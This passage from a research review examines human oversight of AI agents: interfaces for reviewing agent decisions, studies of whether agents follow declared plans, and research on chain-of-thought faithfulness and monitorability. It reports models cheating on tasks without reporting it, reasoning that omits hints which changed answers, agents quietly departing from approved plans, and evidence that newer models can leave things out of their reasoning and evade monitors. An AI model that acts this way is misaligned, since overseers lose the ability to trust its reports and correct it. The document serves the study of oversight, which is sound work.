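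Suppose someone first estimates an effect of 2, sees a result of 10 and changes their estimate to 6. They moved 4 of the 8 points toward the result, so the weight is 4 divided by 8, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

When people saw several analyses, they gave extreme results less weight, by about 0.28, and their final estimates were closer to the middle of the range. They also spent 138 seconds longer on the display and found the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three had a smaller additional effect.

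Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues interpret the lower weight as less overreliance. However, the comparison favoured the map because the single analysis was always an extreme one, and a typical result would have been less misleading. People who see results on both sides also have an obvious reason not to shift their view far in either direction, even if they don't understand the choices behind those results. One participant picked the analysis that best matched their own beliefs.

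The study gives better evidence that people need help thinking of alternatives. The researchers asked the 48 people what they would try next, and only six named a specific factor or model to change.

Experts designed the alternative analyses for this study. An agent in actual use would have to think of the alternatives itself and use computing time on them. If it never noticed that ticket prices depended on residency, the teacher could not learn this from its map.

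### Reviewing choices while the agent works

When a task takes a few minutes, the user can look at the agent's choices before it finishes. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who use agents daily for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Ten said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but participants mostly found its running record hard to follow. Those who turned to something else tended to lose focus on the main task.

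The Sidecar system adds a second chat beside the agent's. A separate language model reads the user's request, the agent's written reasoning and its work so far, and lists decisions that the request didn't specify. For example, if the user is building a web tool for a shared meal, Sidecar might list the formula the agent chose to calculate the number of dishes. The user can discuss these decisions with Sidecar, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work.

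Sixteen people made either short videos or small web tools, once with Sidecar and once without it. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale:

| | With Sidecar | Without Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Felt involved in what the agent was doing | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Mental demand | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 13% | 35% |

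While the agent was still working, six people discovered decisions they didn't want. One of them said that, without Sidecar, they hadn't understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface.

Part of the extra mental effort came from suggestions that arrived too quickly or concerned steps too far ahead. Other suggestions were about the wrong kind of choice. For example, a designer who had deliberately left the algorithms to the agent wanted to hear about spacing and fonts. The sessions lasted only an hour, and five people said novelty had contributed to their interest.

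Many participants focused more on Sidecar than on the code in the main chat, so it matters whether Sidecar describes the agent's decisions correctly. The study measured how people used and rated the descriptions, but not how accurate they were. Users can check a claim when Sidecar quotes the agent's code, but when it relies on the agent's written reasoning, its accuracy also depends on whether that reasoning reflects how the agent made the choice.

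### Making sense of long runs

It is impractical for operators to watch an agent that works for hours. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose agents ran for under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All of them had trouble working out afterwards what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another confirmed that the agent had followed the intended plan, but later found a coding error that affected the result.

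A written plan doesn't let operators fully anticipate an agent's actions, because it leaves many choices open. For example, a plan might include testing the most promising hypotheses but not list them. The agent can then drop a good hypothesis without departing from the plan.

Atlas displays a finished run as a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, along with the reasons it recorded. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on topics they had chosen, one in Atlas and the other in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. The researchers had 20 minutes to review each run.

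Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary window. The ordinary window's log contained the same postponed and rejected directions, but participants had trouble finding them in the text. Several treated the rejected branches in Atlas as a list of ideas for their next experiment.

Atlas also reduced workload, from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale, whereas Sidecar and the path maps increased it. This is probably because people using Atlas had to review a large run with or without it, and the tree made the run easier to search. The other two systems gave people extra material to consider.

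All of these are people's own ratings. The study didn't test whether anyone could find a bad decision planted in a run. The tree may also miss choices that the agent never recorded as choices. For example, if an agent sets a limit of 20 samples without considering any other number, there may be no rejected branch to display.

### Interfaces and tired reviewers

These results give some support to the view that better interfaces can keep human review meaningful. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that interfaces alone will not be enough, because overseeing an agent gradually makes people worse at it. Repeated approval requests tire users, who stop reading them closely and start taking shortcuts, such as treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Users also get less practice at the underlying work and become less able to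 judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. The paper presents this as a potential risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

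They accept that better tools are part of the solution and recommend some, such as having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's. But explanations take attention and skill to use, and they expect reviewers' attention and skill to decline. They argue that no interface can fully make up for a long, tiring session or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. They therefore also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have people regularly do the work without an agent, and prevent anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

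The position paper reports no experiment, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from users' accounts. But the interface studies can't refute it, because nearly all their participants used a new tool for a single session, when they were likely to be most curious about it. The longest trial was a follow-up in which six people used Atlas for about a week.

Felder and colleagues cite a longer-term study in which people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents came to approve more of them and comment less. Fatigue could explain this, but so could better code or reviewers learning which changes were safe.

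However, people can also review plans superficially when they aren't tired. Most people trusted the flawed currency plan in a study designed to last about half an hour. Reviewers may need a display that exposes this kind of flaw when they are new to the task, and a break once they are experienced.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, which could help settle the question. If developers using a tool like Waypoint still caught planted errors after six months, that would be good evidence that an interface can sustain careful review. If they approved more plans and caught fewer errors, the case for breaks and rotation would be much stronger. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to evaluate staff.

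## Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

An approved plan helps an operator anticipate an agent's actions only if the agent carries it out. Felder and colleagues found that agents followed 42 of 51 developer requests. Two larger studies measured how closely agents followed plans over thousands of runs, one using plans supplied by the researchers and the other using plans the agent wrote itself.

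An agent that departs from someone else's plan has disregarded an instruction, perhaps one that didn't suit it, whereas an agent that departs from its own plan has wrongly predicted its own behaviour.

### Scoring a run against a supplied plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a harness that lets a language model read, edit and test code. The agent had to fix reported bugs in real software projects. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a plan with four phases:

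1. Navigate: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduce: write a test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
4. Validate: test the patch.

The researchers wrote a program that assigns each action to a phase, and it agreed almost perfectly with two people who labelled 320 actions by hand. They then calculated three scores:

- Phase compliance is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run at least once.
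- Order compliance uses the first appearance of each phase. It is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Phase fidelity falls when the agent does other things. It is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined.

Overall plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

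plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)<sup>1/3</sup>

In one of their example runs, the agent began writing tests at step 1, before it had read the code. It first navigated at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. Three of the four phases (reproduce, patch and validate) first appear in the right order, so order compliance is 0.75. In another run, the agent read the code, patched it and submitted the result without any tests. The table gives their overall scores, assuming that neither run contained other kinds of action, and adds an invented third run for comparison:

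| Run | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes tests before reading the code | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Skips both testing phases | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Follows the plan and also runs the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The agent did not fix the bug in either real run, including the one that scored 0.91. The invented run, in which the agent does something useful, scores about the same. A skipped phase also counts twice, because it lowers both phase compliance and order compliance.

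The score doesn't measure how well the agent performed a phase, so one useless test counts as validation. It also doesn't measure whether the agent edited the right file. The plans that developers approve usually name files and features, and an agent could depart from all of those details and still score 1.

### Changing the plan to see whether the agent follows it

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, each with the standard plan, with no plan and with six variations of the plan. Two variations left out a testing phase, two added an extra task, one moved patching before reproduction, and one repeated the standard plan every five steps. Like the altered activations in the Sokoban studies, these variations test whether the plan controls what the agent does. If it does, changing the plan should change the agent's actions.

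Devstral-small followed the standard plan most consistently, though it often did other things as well. It went through much the same phases without a plan, presumably because it had learned this workflow in training. When given a plan that put patching before reproducing the bug, it usually kept the old order. Its average order compliance on the bugs it fixed was 0.75, the same score an agent would get by always ignoring the new order. It therefore adhered closely to the standard plan partly because the plan happened to match its habits.

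The other models departed from the standard plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but left out phases or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance. Yet removing the plan caused the largest drop in bugs fixed for the two DeepSeek models, so a plan can improve an agent's work even if the agent follows it loosely.

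Repeating the plan every five steps improved DeepSeek-V3's compliance and raised success rates for all four models. This supports the researchers' suspicion that a plan loses influence as file contents and error messages fill the prompt.

Overall, agents did worse with a plan that was missing a phase than with no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, fixed far fewer bugs when the plan omitted validation. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are harder to interpret because it often wrote its tool requests in the wrong format. It did so on 413 of 497 bugs when the only change was an instruction to summarise the work at the end, which has little to do with planning.

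A detailed plan can contain more damaging errors. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a stronger model had written a plan that required an agent to add code to a file that did not exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for the file and never produced a patch, although it had fixed the same bug with the standard plan.

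Plan compliance fell by an average of 13 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs. The DeepSeek models often went back and forth between reading and patching without reaching validation. The comparison covered only the 31 bugs that at least one model could fix. But if the pattern holds, plans are less reliable on harder tasks, where an operator has most reason to consult them.

### Plans that agents write themselves

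In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents choose a kind of plan, write it and then act with the plan in their prompt. The agents could choose a predefined plan, which is a fixed list of steps; a sequential plan, which they could revise after each step; a hierarchical plan, which divides the task into subgoals and smaller steps; or a search plan, which sets out several alternatives. The tasks were household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), actions on websites (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified).

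A program checked whether each agent had followed its plan. It removed any text in the plan that didn't describe an action, then matched the remaining steps to what the agent did. A run passed only if the agent carried out every step in the planned order, with any number of other actions in between. In one example, the agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It looked on two countertops before it found the mug, which the check allows. If the mug had already been in the sink and the agent had sensibly gone straight there, the run would have failed.

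The table shows the percentage of runs that passed, by the number of steps in the plan:

| Tasks | Model | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 27 | 53 | 37 | 21 | 0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 24 | 67 | 37 | 10 | 1 |
| | Gemma 4 | 22 | 92 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 45 | 73 | 39 | 31 | 10 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 36 | 62 | 32 | 18 | 9 |
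| | Gemma 4 | 28 | 70 | 25 | 13 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 25 | 33 | 26 | 16 | 21 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 24 | 48 | 22 | 14 | 6 |
| | Gemma 4 | 12 | 33 | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 68 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 45 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 42 | 66 | 59 | 40 | 18 |
| | Gemma 4 | 61 | 76 | 66 | 54 | 52 |

The overall figures range from 12 to 68 per cent. The range in the paper's abstract, 22 to 45 per cent, leaves out WebArena and Gemma 4's result on bug fixes.

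A check that requires every step to match will fail long plans more often. If an agent had a 90 per cent chance of matching each step, it would pass on 73 per cent of three-step plans and 39 per cent of nine-step plans. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 passed on 73 per cent of its shortest plans and 10 per cent of those with eight to ten steps, so the strictness of the check probably explains only part of the decline. Harder tasks may also need longer plans, and the agents were limited to 24 actions.

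The check is also a rough measure. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. After correcting for chance, their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the program's agreement with each of them was about the same (0.31 and 0.34). An operator who reads a plan may therefore disagree with a colleague about whether the agent followed it.

### Executors that enforce the plan

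Oota and colleagues address this by taking control of the plan away from the model. They wrote a separate program, called an executor, for each kind of plan. The hierarchical executor, for example, selects one subtask at a time and gives it to the model, which chooses how to do it.

The table shows how often DeepSeek-V4 completed its tasks:

| | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Enforced, model picks the kind of plan | Enforced, best single kind of plan |
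|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 48% | 72% | 92% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38% | 36% | 42% | 44% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 46% | 47% | 46% | 58% (search) |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference, while enforcing one helped a great deal on ALFWorld and less elsewhere. The last column overstates the benefit of enforcement because the researchers picked the best kind of plan after seeing the results on the same tasks.

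Search also benefits from an executor that tries about three plans on each task, restarts the environment before each one, and has a model choose the best attempt. The extra attempts don't explain the whole gain, since three attempts without a plan, judged in the same way, succeeded on only 53 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. But an operator can seldom let an agent carry out three plans and keep one, because a warehouse robot can't undo a collision and an agent that has bought the wrong tickets may not get a refund.

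Making an agent follow a plan's steps in order doesn't ensure that it finishes the plan. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans had an average of 13.7 steps, and the agent completed 2.0 of them within its limits. It finished the whole plan on only 0.5 per cent of tasks, even though this kind of plan had the highest success rate. An operator who relied on the plan would have expected, on average, about 12 steps that the agent didn't complete.

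Enforcing a plan also doesn't make it a good one. On ALFWorld, another model's ratings of plan quality barely predicted success (correlations no stronger than 0.18). The models were also poor at matching the kind of plan to the task, and shuffling their choices between tasks would have worked about as well. An executor carries out a bad choice as strictly as a good one, and the predefined executor keeps going through its list even after a step fails.

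*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* tests a looser form of enforcement called LivePlan. A rule-based monitor checks each action before SWE-agent runs it. If the action would skip a phase, the monitor blocks it and sends the agent advice, but after five blocks in a row it lets the action through. The monitor also checks for loops and long periods without progress. A stronger model writes some of the advice. On SWE-bench Pro, Liu and colleagues report that LivePlan raised DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 22 to 34 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 13 to 28 per cent.

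Most of the improvement from LivePlan depended on the stronger model's suggestions, so better adherence to the plan was probably not the main reason for it. With the same monitor but only ready-made advice, the gains shrank from 12 to 3 points for DeepSeek-V3 and from 15 to 6 for Gemini. Many agents also succeeded without following the plan. Among the runs where LivePlan turned a failure into a success, agents had skipped phases in 72, and the monitor eliminated the skipping in only 37 of those.

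### Older and smaller models

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The four models in *From Plan to Action* date from 2025 or earlier. Oota and colleagues used newer models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B), but these are small or fast open-weight models. The studies' percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a leading agent departs from its plan today.

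There are signs that newer models follow their plans more closely. The LivePlan monitor caught DeepSeek-V3 trying to skip a phase in 80.7 per cent of SWE-bench Pro runs, but caught the newer MiniMax-M2.5 doing so in only 1.9 per cent. However, MiniMax-M2.5 may have learned the standard workflow in training, as Devstral-small apparently had. If so, it might follow an unfamiliar plan less closely.

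In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 reported failures in Reddit posts about AI agents. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31 per cent of the reports at the start of 2025 to 21 per cent by June 2026. This is a share of all reports, so it could also have fallen because users complained more about other problems, such as agents that run for hours without progress.

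### When an agent should depart from its plan

An agent writes its plan before it has done most of the work, so it often learns something that the plan didn't allow for. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), agents explored websites and then rewrote their plans. The new plans were less like human-written ones, with perfect matches falling from 61 to 56 per cent for plans in ordinary language, but the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals. Liu and colleagues also found bugs that agents could fix only without the standard plan. With the plan, they wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept trying to satisfy it. The researchers warn that the models may have remembered some of the fixes from training. They conclude that strict compliance with a plan is neither necessary nor always beneficial.

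The opposite mistake, which aviation researchers call plan continuation error, is to continue with a plan that no longer fits. It accounts for 0.5 per cent of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found, compared with 11.5 per cent for departures from an agreed plan. These figures don't establish that agents depart from plans too often, because nobody would have reason to complain about a sensible departure that worked, and a user may not notice that an agent has stuck to an outdated plan.

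The argument against departing from a declared plan is that other people may have already acted on it. A developer who has approved changes to three files may tell a colleague that the rest are safe to edit. If the agent then edits a fourth file because it found a better solution there, its work improves, but the developer no longer knows what it will do and the colleague may lose an afternoon's work. The Overcooked agent's dropped subtasks caused the same problem within seconds. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase one complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

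Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, puts a price on this disruption. When part of a plan fails, the agent can repair it or write a new one. A repair usually changes fewer steps but may leave a worse plan. Let Δ be the loss in quality from repairing, *c*<sub>R</sub> and *c*<sub>P</sub> the computing costs of repairing and replanning, and *D*<sub>R</sub> and *D*<sub>P</sub> the number of changes each makes to the plan. The agent should repair if the cost of each change to the people who rely on the plan is above

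σ* = (Δ + *c*<sub>R</sub> − *c*<sub>P</sub>) / (*D*<sub>P</sub> − *D*<sub>R</sub>)

Suppose repairing a plan makes two changes and replanning makes seven, but the repaired plan takes 10 minutes longer to carry out. If both options need the same amount of computation, the repair avoids five changes in exchange for those 10 minutes, so the threshold is 2 minutes per change. An agent working alone should replan. If each change takes a team 5 minutes of rereading and rearranging, the agent should repair the plan.

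Tewari concludes that when replanning takes no effort, the only reason to keep a plan is that others depend on it. The argument is mathematical, and the numerical tests check the model's consistency rather than its fit to real teams. Anyone applying the model would still have to estimate how much a change of plan would disrupt others, which will vary between a colleague waiting for a particular file and a manager who only wants the result.

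### Announcing a change of plan

An agent can change its plan and remain predictable if it reports the change before acting on it. *Plover* (2026) describes an interface that supports this for agents operating graphical programs. When the agent appears to be stuck, the system proposes a small repair to the plan, which the user can review. Users can also request changes. The system then edits only the relevant part of the plan, and the agent acts once the user approves. Because the edits are small, the user doesn't have to reread the whole plan.

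Felder and colleagues similarly argue that an agent should have to get approval again when the scope or assumptions of its plan change, and that its final record should show where it deviated from the plan. A record alone would help the developer check the work but would come too late for the colleague who was editing the fourth file.

Announcements would work better for deliberate changes of plan than for lapses, because an agent that forgets to validate its patch has no new plan to report. A separate monitor like LivePlan's could catch the omission and alert the operator. But its rules cover broad phases such as testing, so it would miss an edit to the wrong file during the expected phase unless someone also gave it the list of approved files.

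Frequent announcements could also produce the tired, automatic approvals that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Tewari's reasoning suggests that an agent should ask for approval only when a change affects something people rely on. The warehouse robot should tell the worker before it switches aisles, but it can scan the shelves in a different order without interrupting anyone.

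## Written reasoning as an account of why an agent acted

Between actions, many language-model agents write a chain of thought, which is text that works through what they have found and what to do next. A developer whose agent has edited a file without permission may look there for the reason. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

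An agent's written reasoning can be part of the computation that leads to an action, or it can accompany an action that the model would have taken anyway. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and it produces each one with a single pass through its layers, called a forward pass. The number of layers limits how much calculation the model can do in one pass. Whatever the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so it can use the text to hold intermediate results, much as a person does long multiplication on paper.

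Suppose a language model steers the warehouse robot. It writes that the battery is at 18 per cent and each trip uses 7, so two more trips would leave 4, which is below the reserve of 5. It then sends the robot down aisle 2, past the charger. If the model can't do these sums in one pass, it uses the written text to choose the aisle, and changing the 7 to a 3 should make it choose aisle 1. But the model may have chosen aisle 2 only because its instructions mention that the supervisor likes that aisle. It could still write the same sentences about the battery, and changing the 7 wouldn't affect the route. A worker couldn't tell from the text how the model had made its choice.

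### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced an influential test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a cue to a question, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, to push the model towards a particular answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this as a test of whether the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. If an unmentioned cue changes the answer, some of its influence may be bypassing the text.

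Later studies turned the test into a rate. They count only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

If a hint changes the answers to 40 out of 100 questions and the reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25 per cent. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on their answers.

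The AI company Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* used six kinds of hint to test whether models' written reasoning mentioned what had influenced their answers. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that a model has disclosed what influenced it. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

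Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, averaging 53.9 per cent when the hint was a user's or expert's opinion. Young cites another study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model's reasoning is.

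The rates also depend on the marking method. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on someone's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

An operator who reads only an agent's final message will also miss much of what its working contains. In a keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' working but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young concludes that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in the answer, but a keyword count is not enough to show this, because a final answer is a summary and would leave out most of the working anyway.

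### Cutting and replacing the text

Lanham and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They altered the reasoning of Claude models by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, and checked whether the answer changed. This is like changing the 7 to a 3 in the robot's battery calculation. Young reports that the answer depended on the text in some tasks, but in others the model gave much the same answer whatever the text contained.

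Model size also mattered. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* recounts that a model with 13 billion parameters depended on its reasoning more than much smaller or much larger models did. A small model may not be able to use its reasoning, and a large one may not need to. As the paper's title suggests, a model can therefore score as unfaithful because it is good at the questions. If a robot's model can determine without written calculations that the battery won't last, deleting those calculations won't change the robot's route, even if they correctly describe the reason for it.

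The hint test and the deletion test can give conflicting results for the same text. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran the hint test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the switched answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then replaced the whole chain of thought in those supposedly unfaithful cases with three dots. This changed more than 20 per cent of the answers in many settings, and 60 per cent in one, so the reasoning had affected some answers even though it left out the hint. Even in that one setting, 40 per cent of the answers stayed the same.

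Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out a hint often makes reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful, because sentences cannot describe all of a network's computation. To test this, they sampled many answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance was nearly 90 per cent for one model with 16 samples. Taking more samples barely raised the chance for hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, which suggests that those omissions had a different cause.

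This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an operator usually reads only one chain of thought, from the run that actually happened. If each sample had the same 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.87<sup>16</sup>). An omission can matter to the operator as much as a false statement. If the robot's text correctly describes the battery but leaves out the supervisor's preference, the worker will predict the wrong aisle as soon as the robot is charged.

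### Tasks that are too hard without writing

Hint tests typically use hints that a model can understand at once, such as a line giving the correct answer, so the model doesn't need to write about the hint to use it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines what happens when the hint takes work to understand.

METR's researchers collected mathematics problems that the models consistently got wrong and gave them clues to the answers. Some clues were trivial, while others required a calculation or the solution to a separate brainteaser. The researchers estimated how confident a model could be of each clue's meaning without writing anything, and counted the clue as requiring written reasoning if that confidence was 1 per cent or less. A model that then solved the problem had almost certainly used the clue.

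METR also separated two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one is also satisfied if the text shows every major step from the clue to the answer. METR illustrates the difference with a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2":

| What the model writes | Strict standard | Relaxed standard |
|---|---|---|
| It dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, which is 16, and it later adds 7 | Fails | Passes |
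| The image seems to indicate 23 | Passes | Passes |
| Divine inspiration has revealed the answer 23 | Fails | Fails |

Models were unreliable by the strict standard, even with hard clues. When METR applied the relaxed standard to 21,272 runs in which the clue required written reasoning, it found only three plausible failures, which may have been labelling errors.

The relaxed standard is useful for catching a model using a clue, but less useful for predicting what the model will do. For example, the first text in the table gives the right sums but a false source for them, so a reader who believed it would not expect the model to fail without the clue.

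METR then gave another language model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the written reasoning but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used a clue. It detected 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that didn't. It did almost as well with trivial clues, even though the reasoning often didn't acknowledge using them. The problems in the clue runs were harder than those in the other runs, so o3 may partly have detected the solver's difficulty with the problem rather than its use of a clue.

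Even a detector this accurate would raise many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a clue, it would flag about 99 of those and 376 of the others, so roughly four in five alarms would be false. An operator who had to investigate each alarm might soon tire, like the reviewers Mitchell and colleagues describe.

METR used special prompts to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this might have made them mention the clues unusually often. The results also apply only to behaviour that requires written reasoning. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested models for cheating on tasks and found that all of them attempted to cheat. The models often didn't reason about the cheating in their chains of thought and didn't reliably report it when asked. This may be because many shortcuts are as easy to take as METR's trivial clues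 were to read.

Written reasoning can still help people investigate an agent's mistakes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined records of an agent's failures on simulated household tasks. The agent had written reasoning at 310 of the 311 steps where the errors occurred. In some cases it wrote as if an unfinished step were already done. Language models acting as judges needed this text to locate the errors.

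### Monitoring written reasoning in 2026

Much of this research is about automated monitors. A monitor is typically a second language model that reads an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can stop the agent or alert a person. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a monitor may correctly flag a file deletion because of one suspicious sentence in the agent's reasoning, even if the rest misdescribes why the agent wanted to delete the file.

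In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called monitoring an AI's written reasoning promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better with the written reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

By late 2026, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

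The most important of these trends for METR's argument is that models can now do harder work without writing it down. According to the institute's figures, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without written working even when they would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, and competition problems differ from office tasks. But METR classified its clues by what models from 2025 could work out without writing, and some clues that required writing then may not require it now.

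Recent models are also better at following instructions to leave things out of their reasoning, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only by explicitly asking models to leave things out, and has no figures on how often it happens in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful for behaviour that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning.

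OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models that predicted text better after their initial training could also reason better without writing. Some changes to a network's design improved this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. If so, making models more capable makes them harder to monitor, even if nobody sets out to hide anything.

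The finding about reinforcement learning differs from an earlier one by OpenAI, which reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, that further training after the initial stage reduced this control, and that both results were good news for monitoring. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) notes that the later increase in control appeared in Astra-class models, so the earlier pattern may not hold for newer models.

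OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less* distinguishes two reasons why reasoning text can be informative: the model may need it for the task, or it may tend to disclose its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. A model that can solve a problem without written reasoning may therefore still write it out. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) likewise treats as an open question whether models with more control over their reasoning are harder to monitor.

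However, direct measurements agree with the proxies. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, in which the company reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Mills (2026) points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while they get harder to monitor, so this finding doesn't mean that Astra misbehaves more.

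Training might also reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model to retain as much information as possible about its eventual output in its reasoning. The method substantially restored monitorability in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made less informative, and improved it in ordinary models.

### Reading a language model's activations

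If written reasoning becomes less informative, engineers could try to read a model's intentions from its activations, as researchers did with the Sokoban agent. This is harder with language models because a Sokoban network has activations corresponding to each square of the board, while a coding agent's possible actions include any command it can type.

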